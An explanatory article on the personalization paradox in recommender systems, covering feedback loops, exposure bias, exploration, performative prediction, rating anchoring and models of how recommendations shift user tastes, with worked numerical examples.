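# The personalization paradox: how systems tailored to users change the users

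## What the personalization paradox is

The personalization paradox is that a system built to fit a person also changes that person's choices and behaviour. Researchers study it in music and video feeds, online shops, search engines, fitness apps and, more recently, AI writing assistants. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) give the example of a Spotify user who skips a "guilty pleasure" because they expect that playing it through would fill their queue with similar songs. One participant in their research reported sometimes liking a song but withholding the thumbs-up, because "I don't want my feed filled with similar artists/videos".

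A listener might skip a song they want to hear to avoid a flood of similar recommendations. The service records only the skip, which its software counts as a sign of dislike, and it offers less music of that kind. The listener avoids the flood but misses the song, and the service now has a less accurate picture of their taste.

### Modelling a person, then adapting to them

Personalization means building a model of a user and changing the system to suit that model. Zhu, Dallal and colleagues (2021), in *Personalization Paradox in Behavior Change Apps*, divide it into two steps. User modelling estimates a person's preferences, skills or likely behaviour, such as which films they enjoy, how well they play a game or how much algebra they know. Adaptation then changes what the system shows or does based on that estimate. Zanker, Rook and Jannach (2019), in *Measuring the impact of online personalisation*,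 list what a system can change: the layout of the screen, the content on it, and when and how the system approaches the user.

The user model relies on two kinds of signals. Explicit feedback is what people give on purpose, such as a star rating or a tap on "Not interested". It is clear but scarce, since most people rarely give it. Implicit feedback is what the system collects from ordinary behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and time spent on a video. It is far more plentiful but much harder to interpret. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives some reasons: a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a present for somebody else, and a missing click may only mean that the person never saw the item.

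People also know that the system tracks these signals, which makes the distinction less clear. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Many deliberately used ordinary actions to influence what they were shown, clicking on a post to get more like it or swiping quickly past one to get fewer. The researchers call this "intentional implicit feedback". It looks the same in the platform's data as unintentional feedback.

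Collaborative filtering uses signals from many users to predict what one person will like. It finds users whose ratings or purchases resemble that person's, then recommends things they liked that the person has not tried. If Ana and Ben have rated twenty films almost identically and Ben loved a twenty-first, the system offers it to Ana. Nobody has to describe the film or ask Ana what she looks for in one. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), who were choosing stories for Yahoo's front page, note in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* that the method works well when many people have consumed the same things and the catalogue hardly changes. It has little data on a new item, which nobody has rated, or a new visitor, who has no history.

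Almost all news items are new, so the Yahoo team used a multi-armed bandit, a method named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each article is an "arm". The program shows one, records whether the reader clicks, and updates its estimate of how often people click on that article. If it always showed the current leader, it could miss a better article that had an unlucky start, so it must sometimes show articles it has little data on. The simplest version picks an article at random some small fraction of the time. The Yahoo version estimates the chance of a click from features of the reader and the article, adds a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, and shows the article with the highest total. On a dataset of more than 33 million events, it gained 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard bandit that treated all readers alike. But it still collects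 no data on how a reader would have reacted to the articles it didn't show.

### The assumption that a click reflects the item

Both methods treat a user's reaction to an item as information about that item. This relies on the exogeneity assumption that the reaction depends on the item and the user's tastes, but not on the algorithm that chose the item. In symbols, P(behaviour | item, algorithm) = P(behaviour | item), where the user's tastes are left implicit.

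Developers have good reasons to want users to react to an item in the same way whichever algorithm offers it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives the example of a viewer who skips a video on YouTube. If the viewer would have skipped it under any algorithm, YouTube can attribute the skip to taste and choose the next videos accordingly. The assumption also lets developers reuse data. They usually test a new method on old records by hiding part of the record, training the method on the rest, and scoring its predictions against the hidden part. A good score is evidence of how the method would do in real use only if people would react to the same items in the same way when a different method offered them. Without the assumption, developers would have to gather fresh data from live users for every algorithm they wanted to compare.

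Cen, Ilyas and Mądry model the platform as holding several candidate descriptions of a user and updating the weight on each by Bayes' rule. The new weight on a description is proportional to its old weight multiplied by the probability that such a user would have done what this user just did. For the listener who skips songs, an example with invented numbers has two descriptions, a soul fan who skips one soul song in five and a person who dislikes soul and skips four in five. If the two start with equal weight, one skip raises the weight on "dislikes soul" to 80 percent, and a second raises it to 94 percent. The calculation is correct, but it wrongly assumes that one of the two descriptions fits the listener. A fan who skips soul songs to keep the queue varied fits neither, and the more such a fan skips, the more weight the system puts on "dislikes soul."

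### From a 2015 article to a conflict between two steps

The term, in the sense used here, comes from a 2015 article by Jarno Koponen on the technology news site TechCrunch. Koponen argued that personalization promises to adjust a person's digital experience to their interests but also "is used to shape you, to influence you". The article's concern was that people could lose agency when algorithms they can neither inspect nor understand make decisions for them and reduce the choices they see.

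Ontañón and Zhu (2021), in *The Personalization Paradox*, found this insightful but abstract, and tried to say exactly where the conflict lies. They argue that the two steps of personalization work against each other. User modelling tries to measure something about a person, such as a taste in films. Adaptation then changes the surroundings in which the person acts on that taste. A large body of work in psychology holds that preferences and behaviour depend on surroundings, so adaptation disturbs what user modelling measured.

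The disturbance causes different problems depending on whether the user model was right. Suppose Netflix wrongly classes a viewer as interested only in science fiction and recommends nothing else. The viewer watches some of it because there are no alternatives, which produces data that seem to confirm the error and creates a self-reinforcing loop. Now suppose the model was right and the viewer did prefer science fiction when all the genres were on offer. Once science fiction fills the screen, the viewer may start to want documentaries. The viewer has then become a moving target, because the model describes a preference that the adaptation has since changed. The conflict is most acute in systems whose whole purpose is to change people, such as the fitness app that Zhu and colleagues built to get people walking more, because success makes their user models out of date.

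Ontañón and Zhu base their argument mostly on imagined viewers like these. They explain how the conflict can arise, but not how often it does or how large the effects are.

Ontañón and Zhu attribute the term "personalization paradox" to Koponen, but some later papers credit them with inventing it. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, write that Ontañón and Zhu "coined" the term. They also quote Koponen's sentences as Ontañón and Zhu's, although Ontañón and Zhu attribute those to Koponen too.

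Marketing researchers have also used the phrase "personalization paradox" for something else. In *Unraveling the personalization paradox*, Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues (2015) apply it to a puzzle about advertising. An advertisement that draws on a customer's data is more relevant, which ought to bring more clicks. But it can also reveal that a company has been collecting data without asking, which makes the customer feel vulnerable and stay away. In their experiments, more personalized advertisements made people more willing to click when the company had gathered its information openly, but not when it had done so covertly. They also describe how the clothing retailer Urban Outfitters began tailoring its website to each customer's gender, but quickly stopped after complaints that this was "too close for comfort".

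Other writers call this the privacy–personalization paradox, which is a clearer name. It concerns whether people will accept a personalized service. Koponen's version is about how the service then affects people, and it applies just as much to those who accept it gladly. The two overlap because a person who distrusts data collection may start to hide their clicks, which also distorts the user model.

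### Three routes of influence

"Shaping" a person can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about personalization comes from confusing them. The simplest is narrowing the person's options. The system shows more of some things and less of others, and people choose from what they are shown, so their choices change even if their tastes stay the same.

Preference shift is a deeper change, in which the person comes to want something different. After months of hearing a particular kind of music, a listener may come to love it or get sick of it. Either way, they would still have the new taste when using another service or visiting a record shop.

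In strategization, people adapt their behaviour to what they believe about the algorithm in order to get better results later, while their options and tastes stay the same. The listener who skips an enjoyable song is doing this. So was a participant in the research by Cen and colleagues who gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. It counts as strategization even if the person's belief about how the algorithm works is quite mistaken.

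The exogeneity assumption can still hold when the algorithm only narrows a person's options, because the mix of items changes but the person's reaction to any given item does not. It fails under preference shift, because the algorithm's earlier choices have changed how the person reacts now. It also fails under strategization, because the person is reacting partly to what they think the algorithm will do next.

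A click record doesn't show why a user's behavior changed. Suppose jazz made up 30 percent of the songs a listener played to the end in January and 60 percent in June. The listener may finish half of whatever comes up, and the service may have raised jazz from 30 to 60 percent of the queue. Or the queue may have stayed the same while the listener grew fond of jazz. Or the listener may like jazz no more than before, but sit through mediocre jazz tracks in the hope that the service will turn up a few good ones. The right response depends on which explanation is true. In the first case, the service has mostly measured its own queue. In the second, it should probably update its model, though that doesn't settle whether the new taste has done the listener any good. In the third, it should give those plays less weight.

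If the service also records what it offered, an analyst can divide plays by offers. Suppose the listener still finishes half the jazz and half of everything else. The extra jazz plays then probably came from the queue. But this calculation can't distinguish a new taste from a tactic, because both make the listener finish a larger share of the jazz. Cen and colleagues write that engagement on platforms generally depends on both what users think of the content and how they understand the algorithm, and that platforms have no easy way to separate the two. Real cases are even harder to interpret because a narrow queue can itself create a new taste or bore a listener into trying to steer it.

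Ordinary logs are therefore not enough to tell the routes apart. Researchers can vary what people believe about an algorithm while keeping the songs random, as Cen and colleagues did with their own music player. They can vary what people see and then measure their tastes outside the system. Or they can show people items that the user model would have left out, which is also the most direct way to find out whether the model was right.

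## How a user model confirms its own predictions

Ontañón and Zhu give the example of a viewer whom Netflix wrongly classes as liking only science fiction, and whose own clicks then confirm the mistake. The system estimates the viewer's taste from a short history, say three science-fiction films watched with a visiting nephew. It then shows only science fiction, so the viewer can watch that or nothing. Wanting to watch something, the viewer clicks on the least bad option. The system then retrains on a history that includes one more science-fiction film.

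The clicks in that history are real, but the viewer had no documentaries to click on, so the history looks the same as it would if they disliked documentaries. They may also click less often than before, which suggests a problem, but a model that only compares clicks between genres doesn't use that information. Ontañón and Zhu describe the same loop in predictive text, which pushes writers towards the wording it suggests.

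How fast this happens, and whether it happens at all, depends on how the system turns clicks into its next selection.

### An example with two genres

Suppose a service offers two genres, A and B. Whenever a user sees an item from A they click with probability p, and for B the probability is q. These never change. In each round, the service gives A a share of the feed equal to A's share of the clicks in the last round. If A now has a share x, its clicks are proportional to px and B's to q(1 − x), so on average A's next share is

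px / (px + q(1 − x)).

If the user is equally likely to click on either kind of item (p = q), A's share of the clicks equals its share of the feed, x. For the same user, a feed that starts at 90 percent A stays at 90 percent, and one that starts at 10 percent stays at 10 percent. Either feed looks like a good fit, because its share of A matches the share of clicks that go to A.

If p and q differ, the ratio of A's share to B's share grows by a factor of p/q every round. With p = 0.55 and q = 0.45, the factor is 1.22, which compounds quickly. *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves the same result for a system that suggests papers to cite. From an even start, the share after t rounds approaches 1 − 1/(1 + c^t) as the number of papers grows, where c is the ratio of the two rates.

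| Click rates for A and B | A's share at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 55% and 45% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 55% and 45% | 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 55% and 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The loop doesn't always preserve a mistake. If a user slightly prefers A but the feed starts at 10 percent A, the feed reaches an even split after about 11 rounds and then overshoots toward A. A mistake lasts forever only if the two click rates are equal or if one genre has vanished from the feed. The bottom row describes Ontañón and Zhu's viewer, with documentaries as genre A. The feed shows no documentaries, so the viewer can't click on one, however much they would enjoy it.

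The 98 percent feed does get more clicks, nearly 55 per hundred items compared with 50 for an even split. If clicks are all that matters, the service should show only A. But anyone who inferred the user's interests from the feed would conclude that the user hardly cares for B, even though the user clicks on B almost as often as on A when it is shown.

The speed also depends on how much history the system uses. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends an officer to one of two districts each day. The probability of choosing a district is proportional to the number of incidents ever recorded there, and the officer records only what they find in the district they visit. If crime is equal in both, the long-run split of patrols is random, and every split is equally likely when each district starts with one recorded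 incident. If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, all patrols eventually go to the district with the higher rate.

By a rough calculation from their model, ignoring chance and starting with one recorded incident in each district, the two districts would need about 35 billion recorded incidents in total before the second got 90 percent of the patrols. A system that used only the last round's data would reach that share in about 23 rounds. Real recommenders fall somewhere in between, because they keep some history and discard or discount the rest.

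### Click rates and random slots

A simple improvement is to divide clicks by showings. The service then treats a viewer who clicks on 450 of 900 science-fiction films and 50 of 100 documentaries as liking both equally. If it splits the feed in proportion to these rates, a user who clicks on 55 percent of A items and 45 percent of B items gets a feed that stays at 55 percent A.

Ensign and colleagues do something equivalent by discarding records. If officers spend 90 percent of their days in one district, the system drops 90 percent of the incidents they find there. In simulations based on drug-crime data from Oakland, this roughly recovered the true ratio of incidents between districts.

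The correction has to cover everything that affects exposure. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a machine-learning researcher comes across 90 percent of the papers in their own field and 60 percent of those in physics, and would cite 80 percent of the papers they see in either field. The researcher therefore cites 72 percent of all machine-learning papers and 48 percent of all physics papers. Gupta and colleagues correct for the chance of coming across a paper, which stops the drift in this case because the researcher is equally interested in both fields. But the corrected estimate for each field still rises with the number of papers the recommender suggested from it, so when true interest differs, the favoured field keeps gaining.

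Correct rates aren't enough if the system, unlike Yahoo's news program, always shows the category with the highest rate. If a viewer skips one documentary and watches one science-fiction film, the rates are zero and 100 percent, so the system shows more science fiction. Even if the viewer skips the next fifty films, that one success keeps the science-fiction rate above zero. The documentary rate stays at zero, so the system never shows another documentary.

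*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits (2025)* describes a subtler version. Early samples lead the learner to a wrong description of the options. The option that this description ranks highest then performs about as well as predicted, so the data fit the description and the learner permanently chooses that option over a better one.

People may not fix this by trying things for themselves. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, model a series of customers who each make a few choices between two options after seeing everybody's earlier results. Each customer has some reason to experiment, since a discovery helps with their own later choices. But nobody experiments for the benefit of later customers, and for any fixed number of choices per customer, there is some chance that the whole series gives up on the better option. The model assumes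 a small penalty for each try and a particular kind of prior belief, and the chance of failure could be small in any given case. Banihashem and colleagues also cite earlier results in which learners that never explore do well because the people they serve are varied enough to supply the missing data.

The more reliable remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing some items that the model wouldn't pick. If a tenth of the slots go to a random genre, the science-fiction viewer sees about 50 documentaries in every 1,000 recommendations. Fifty showings typically put the estimated click rate within about 7 percentage points of the truth. That is easily enough to refute the claim that the viewer dislikes documentaries, but not enough to be sure that the viewer prefers them. Random slots are also much less effective if the service keeps using click counts instead of click rates. For the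 user with rates of 55 and 45 percent, A's share of recommendations then settles at about 79 percent.

Exploration reduces clicks when the model was right. If the service would otherwise show only A, the random slots reduce clicks from 55 to 54.5 per hundred items. The loss is small because B is nearly as good. In a huge catalogue where the user would click on only 5 percent of randomly chosen items, the same tenth of the slots would reduce the total to 50. Practical systems therefore tend to explore where their estimates are uncertain, as the Yahoo news program did, rather than over the whole catalogue.

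There is little evidence from live platforms about this downside. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention (2023)* describes a one-month experiment that reserved a slot for new content on a platform with billions of users. Users consumed more fresh content with "a minor impact on short-term user engagement", and creators uploaded more. *Long-Term Value of Exploration (2023)*, a three-month study of a large short-video platform, found that exploration helped new and niche videos get discovered and that the larger pool improved users' long-term experience. Both studies measured the benefit of finding good videos for everyone, but they didn't test whether the random slots corrected a mistaken model of one person, which is what the science-fiction viewer needs.

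### Simulations of many users

The two-genre example leaves out most of what a real recommender does, such as learning from similar users. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates whole communities. Its term "algorithmic confounding" means that a platform's data mix users' preferences with the effects of its earlier recommendations.

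Chaney and colleagues simulate communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At every step, ten new items arrive and each user picks one item they haven't had before, based on what they know of their own taste and how high the item is on the recommendation list. The simulations compare four ordinary recommenders (based on popularity, item content, friends' choices, and patterns in past behaviour) with random recommendations and with an ideal system that has full information about what every user would enjoy. Over 100 steps, each system is trained either once (at the halfway point) or at every step after the first ten.

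Homogenization is measured here as the overlap between each user's choices and those of the most similar other user, minus the overlap that the ideal system produces. The subtraction is needed because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. When the recommenders were trained only once, this excess overlap was small and then went away. With repeated training, it kept growing for all four ordinary recommenders, without a matching gain in how much users enjoyed their choices. Users who got less enjoyment also tended to be more homogenized.

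Since nobody's taste changes in this simulation, and the same recommenders did little harm when trained once, repeated training probably causes the harm. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data for exposure increased enjoyment and reduced homogenization. But the size of the effect was estimated from simulated users, who on average already know 98 percent of an item's value to them before choosing it. Real people know less, so they might follow recommendations more, though they would also have more to gain from good ones.

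In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model users whose interests change as they respond to recommendations. Their simulated user sees 5 of 100 items at a time. Each click or skip slightly changes the user's interest in that item, and for many items a click raises it and a skip lowers it. They call the system degenerate if interests move arbitrarily far from where they started.

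A recommender that knew the user's interests perfectly and always showed the top five items drove those interests apart faster than two bandit programs that had to learn from clicks. Random recommendations did so most slowly. Better prediction can therefore speed up the loop instead of breaking it. Adding a little random noise to the perfect recommender drove interests apart even faster, because the noise helped it find the items on which interest grew fastest. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process.

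This result depends heavily on the assumptions about the user. Under the rule that Jiang and colleagues chose, a user's interest in any item that the system keeps showing will become extreme, even if the system picks the item at random. We can therefore use the simulation to compare how quickly recommenders make interests extreme, but not to learn whether real users behave this way.

More recent simulations start from real records. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchases and concluded that the feedback loop makes each person's purchases more diverse while concentrating total demand on a few popular products. The same team revised this conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026), which adds music listening on Last.fm. They ran eight recommenders for two simulated years, retrained them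 monthly, and varied the "adoption rate", the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing alone.

At the end of the two years, individual consumption was generally more diverse when adoption was higher. The difference was clear on Last.fm but only mild on Amazon. Within each run, however, individual diversity fell month after month, so the team call the gain in diversity "illusory".

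The simulation doesn't show that recommendations reduce diversity. Diversity also fell when the adoption rate was zero, meaning simulated users never followed a recommendation, so recommendations can't have caused that decline. A likelier cause is the rule for how users choose on their own, which draws 40 percent of their options from things they have already consumed often. Comparing users who follow recommendations with users who don't, after the same amount of time, isolates the effect of recommendations, and this comparison showed more diversity among users who follow them.

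The results for the whole population are easier to interpret, and they vary widely. On Amazon, one recommender raised the inequality of demand between products from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption, where 0 means all products sell equally and 1 means one product accounts for all sales. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the overlap between users' purchases. On Last.fm, the largest increase in overlap was about 15 percent, and a method that recommends items similar to past choices slightly reduced it. The loop's effect on a population seems to depend on the algorithm and the catalogue, so a result for one shop doesn't carry over to a music service.

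### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) explains why a service's model may be wrong even if it stops changing when retrained. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A model that influences the data it is judged on can succeed in two ways. It is stable if no other model would have lower error on the data that the first model generates. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events (2025)* describes this as the model producing data that can't refute it. A model is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would itself generate.

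A version of the biased-coin example shows the difference. Suppose a service predicts how likely a viewer is to watch a film, and a higher prediction earns the film a better place on the screen. The viewer's actual chance of watching is 70 percent, plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50 percent. If the service predicts 70 percent, the viewer watches 74 percent of the time. The service retrains and predicts 74 percent, and the viewer watches 74.8 percent of the time. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 75 percent, and the model is stable because the prediction matches the viewer's behaviour.

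A prediction of 83 percent minimizes the service's average squared error, even though the viewer would then watch only 77 percent of the time. Overstating the chance makes the prediction less accurate as a percentage, but it also makes the viewer's behaviour more one-sided and so easier to guess. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, partly because the viewer becomes more predictable. The calculation does not consider whether that is good for the viewer.

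Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how much the data change when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. If people react too strongly, the model can swing back and forth forever, as it would with a viewer who watches exactly what the service expects them to refuse.

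When the reaction is weak and the error measure is well behaved, stable and optimal models are close together. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction (2026)* notes that in general, neither property implies the other. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction (2026)* extends the convergence result to any learning algorithm with "sublinear regret", meaning that the gap between its average error and that of the best fixed model in hindsight shrinks towards zero. Many standard methods meet this condition, so we can expect many systems to end up with models that their own data can't refute.

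These theorems assume that the same model produces the same data whenever the service uses it. That assumption fails for a person who has grown tired of science fiction over the past year. The theory describes well how people react to the current model, but not how earlier models have changed them.

### Where the loop breaks

The loop weakens when the system learns about choices that it didn't arrange. In the policing model, residents' reports provide this information because they come in from both districts wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it, but their formula suggests that reports can remove most of it. In a correct split of patrols between Oakland's two busiest districts, the first would get 57 percent. It gets 100 percent when the system learns only from officers' discoveries, and about 60 percent when reports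 and discoveries are weighted equally. In their simulation of the commercial program PredPol, however, the program still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports in the data.

For a film service, the equivalent might be a title the viewer searches for after hearing about it from a friend. A documentary watched at a friend's house also broadens what the viewer sees, but the service has no record of it, so the user model remains as wrong as before.

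New items also help in some cases. A new release has no record of clicks, so many systems show it to some users to collect one. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a steadily growing catalogue kept interests from becoming extreme under random recommendations and both bandit programs, because no single item stayed on the screen for long. It didn't help with the perfect recommender. It would also do little for a viewer whose model is wrong about a whole genre, because the service would fill the screen with new science fiction.

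A user's boredom works against the loop. Suppose that in the two-genre example, a genre's click rate falls by 2 percentage points for every 10 points of the feed it gains, and rises by as much for every 10 it loses. The rates are still 55 and 45 percent at an even split. They meet at 50 percent when A has three-quarters of the feed, and A's share stops growing there. Jiang and colleagues prove something similar for their model. If exposure pulls interest back towards a resting level without overshooting too far, interest settles instead of moving further and further away. But boredom can correct the feed only if the feed still contains something else to click on.

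Most people also use several services, each with its own model of them. A viewer whom Netflix shows only science fiction may get plenty of documentaries on YouTube. That would give the viewer more variety without correcting Netflix's model. But if both services learned from the same early clicks or bought the same data, they could make the same mistake. The simulations by Chaney, Jiang and Barlacchi and their colleagues all expose users to only one recommender at a time, so they can't show which outcome is more common.

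## How exposure changes what people want

What a service shows people can change what they want, so an accurate user model can become wrong within months. Ontañón and Zhu illustrate this moving-target problem with a science-fiction fan who may come to want documentaries. A change in clicks isn't enough to demonstrate that someone's preferences have shifted. Researchers have to show that the person would now choose differently among the same options, or enjoy the same item more or less than before.

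### Familiarity, boredom and habit

People often come to like things more just because they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. A song that sounds odd the first time may be pleasant by the fifth. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) suggests this effect as one explanation for an experiment in which users preferred articles that were redundant and less diverse. The preference appeared in every experimental group, whether or not an algorithm had chosen the articles. But the clicks don't show that exposure created the liking, because someone who has always cared about football will have seen a lot of football news and will click on more of it.

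Satiation has the opposite effect, making people tire of what they have had too much of. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) cites 2003 work by Wang and Lin suggesting that people quickly get bored with highly personalized recommendations because the items are so similar. Engineers have since built recommenders designed to limit this boredom.

Habit is a third possibility. A listener may start the same playlist every morning without liking it any more than before. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), which reports a field experiment on Spotify, found evidence that personalized recommendations also changed what people looked for on their own. The cause could be habit, a new taste, or listeners learning the names of artists they would already have liked.

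Taking a song away for a while would help distinguish boredom, learned taste and habit. A bored listener should enjoy the song again after a rest. A listener who has learned to like a style should still like it a month later, on any service. A habit may disappear as soon as the playlist is no longer the first thing on the screen. Click records rarely contain such breaks, because a service has little reason to stop recommending something that people play.

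### Ratings that move ratings

Many services display a predicted rating next to a film or product. Psychologists have long known that a number people have just seen can pull their own estimates towards it, even if it came from spinning a wheel of fortune, an effect they call anchoring. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues tested whether predicted ratings affect opinions in the same way, and concluded that the displayed rating "serves as an anchor for the consumer's constructed preference". "Constructed" means that people work out how much they like something when asked, instead of recalling an answer they already had.

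A workshop paper in the *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings* describes three experiments of this kind. In the first, 206 people watched a sitcom episode they had never seen and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Before watching, some read that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 4.5 stars, and others read that it had predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. People who saw the high number gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, those who saw the low number gave it 2.78, and a control group that saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

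Other participants saw the made-up prediction only after watching. Their average ratings were 3.43 and 2.88, so the prediction had roughly the same effect even when it came too late to influence the viewing. This is evidence against the idea that a high prediction makes people enjoy a show more. The prediction probably changed how they translated their experience into a star rating.

The researchers also told some people that the system was in an early stage of development. For this group the averages were 3.08 and 2.83, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. The 2013 article concludes that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is, but this experiment is weak evidence for that. The effect was 0.70 stars with the confident wording and 0.25 with the tentative wording. By a rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads, that 0.45-star gap has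 a standard error of about 0.35, so it could easily be chance.

The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 new participants. Each watched a show for which the system predicted a middling rating. Some saw the actual prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw no prediction. Relative to the system's actual predictions, people who saw a raised number gave ratings 0.52 stars higher than people who saw a lowered one. Ratings did not differ measurably between people who saw the actual prediction and people who saw none.

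In the third, 61 people rated jokes. Each star the researchers added to or took off a prediction moved the rating by about 0.35 stars on average. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but varied a lot between people, from −0.27 to 0.87.

These ratings go back into the user model, so a biased system's effect can build up. Suppose a shop always displays one star more than the customer's last rating, and the figure of 0.35 holds every time. Ratings would rise to 0.35 stars above the customer's real opinion, then 0.47, and would level off at about 0.54, a distortion large enough to matter to a recommender.

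The calculation assumes that people's real opinions don't change, but the experiments can't confirm this because they measured ratings soon after the experience and didn't follow up on what people chose to watch a month later. Later laboratory work suggests that much of the effect is on the rating people give rather than on how much they enjoyed the show. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that showing the prediction as a graphic distorted ratings less than showing it as a number, though no design removed the distortion. Part of the effect arose because the prediction and the rating used compatible scales, which would be odd if the prediction had changed people's enjoyment.

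If a service's only goal is accurate data, preventing users from anchoring on predicted ratings seems to work better than correcting their ratings afterwards. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found such correction very problematic, most likely because anchoring differs so much between users and items. Hiding the prediction until the user has rated the item would prevent anchoring, but it would also remove the information that helps people choose.

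### A model of tastes that follow exposure

Dean and Morgenstern give a formal model of changing tastes. They describe a person at time t by a list of numbers, p_t, with one number for each attribute an item can have, such as a genre or a theme. A second list, q, describes an item in the same terms. Both lists are treated as arrows of length 1, so only their directions matter. The person's affinity for the item is the inner product p_t · q, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

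After the person consumes the item, their new preference is

p_{t+1} = p_t + η(p_t · q)q, rescaled to length 1.

The number η sets how impressionable the person is. The preference moves towards the item if the affinity is positive and away from it if the affinity is negative. When the affinity is positive, the preference moves further the more the person likes the item. Researchers call this pattern biased assimilation and first used the rule to study political opinions.

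Suppose a viewer has a faint liking for horror films, an affinity of 0.17, and η is 0.1. If the service keeps recommending the same kind of horror film, the affinity rises to 0.41 after 10 films, 0.76 after 20 and 0.95 after 30. A viewer who starts with a faint dislike of −0.17 ends up with a strong dislike of −0.95 after the same 30 films.

High ratings are very easy to get in this model. The service only has to find something the person likes slightly and keep recommending it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect ratings then stays below a fixed amount, however long the service runs. So a high rating after 30 films is no evidence that the service found what the viewer wanted at the start, because repeating many other films might have worked just as well.

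Dean and Morgenstern find that a service can recommend things people like without changing their tastes if the catalogue is varied enough and the service mixes its recommendations. Suppose a viewer's taste lies exactly halfway between comedy and horror. Each comedy pulls it one way and each horror film pulls it back by the same amount, so an even mix leaves it roughly where it was. Dean and Morgenstern's algorithm finds such a mix for larger catalogues. The mix lowers ratings a little in the short term, because some items in it suit the viewer less well than the single best match.

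The service also needs to know the person's starting taste, but it can learn this only by making recommendations, each of which changes that taste a bit. Dean and Morgenstern show that under certain conditions, the service can still infer the starting taste from the person's reactions. To do this, it has to know the update rule, which nobody knows for real people.

Dean and Morgenstern point out that the rule also leaves out boredom, so their horror fan never tires of horror. Tastes can also drift this way without personalization. Hązła and colleagues, who proposed the rule in 2019, showed that a population almost surely splits into two opposed camps even if everyone sees the same randomly chosen items.

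### Accurate predictions and bored listeners

Boredom is central to *Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste*, a 2026 paper in the Journal of Cultural Economics by Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto. In his model, enjoyment rises with familiarity, peaks and then falls. Earlier economists had modelled taste as something people build up by consuming, so that more familiarity always means more enjoyment. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight objects that this contradicts the common experience of hearing a favourite song "played to death".

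A recommendation system's predictions can be accurate even as a user's satisfaction falls. Suppose a listener enjoys soul at 8 out of 10 after a break from it, but only at 4 when it plays every day. They enjoy hip-hop at 3 on the first few hearings and at 8 once they are used to it. A service that plays soul every day and hip-hop occasionally learns to predict 4 for soul and 3 for hip-hop, and both predictions are right. If it alternated between the two for long enough, both could score close to 8, but it never collects the data that would show this.

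Knight calls this outcome a self-confirming equilibrium. The platform treats engagement as a measure of the music's fixed quality, but engagement partly depends on how often the platform has played that kind of music before. Such an algorithm can alternate between a good item that it has overplayed and a poor one that it shows just often enough to confirm that it is poor, as Dolan (2026) explains in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*. The algorithm doesn't detect that a rest would restore the good item.

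A platform that understands these effects can still misjudge a change to its algorithm if the test is too short. Companies usually test such changes over weeks or months, but listeners may take years to appreciate a new genre. A three-month test would record their early dislike but end before they came to enjoy the music.

Knight finds that some error in the predictions can make listeners better off in the long run. A noisy system sometimes promotes music that doesn't test well, so listeners hear more unfamiliar styles and fewer overplayed ones. Past a certain point, more noise does harm because the recommendations become useless.

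Exploration has to work differently if taste develops with exposure. When a viewer's taste is fixed, showing them 50 random documentaries over a year gives a fair estimate of how much they like documentaries. But if the taste has to develop, those scattered showings might all fall in the early period when the viewer doesn't yet enjoy them, and the service would have an accurate record of only a first impression. To find out what the viewer could come to like, it would have to keep offering the same unfamiliar kind of film and accept fewer clicks for a while.

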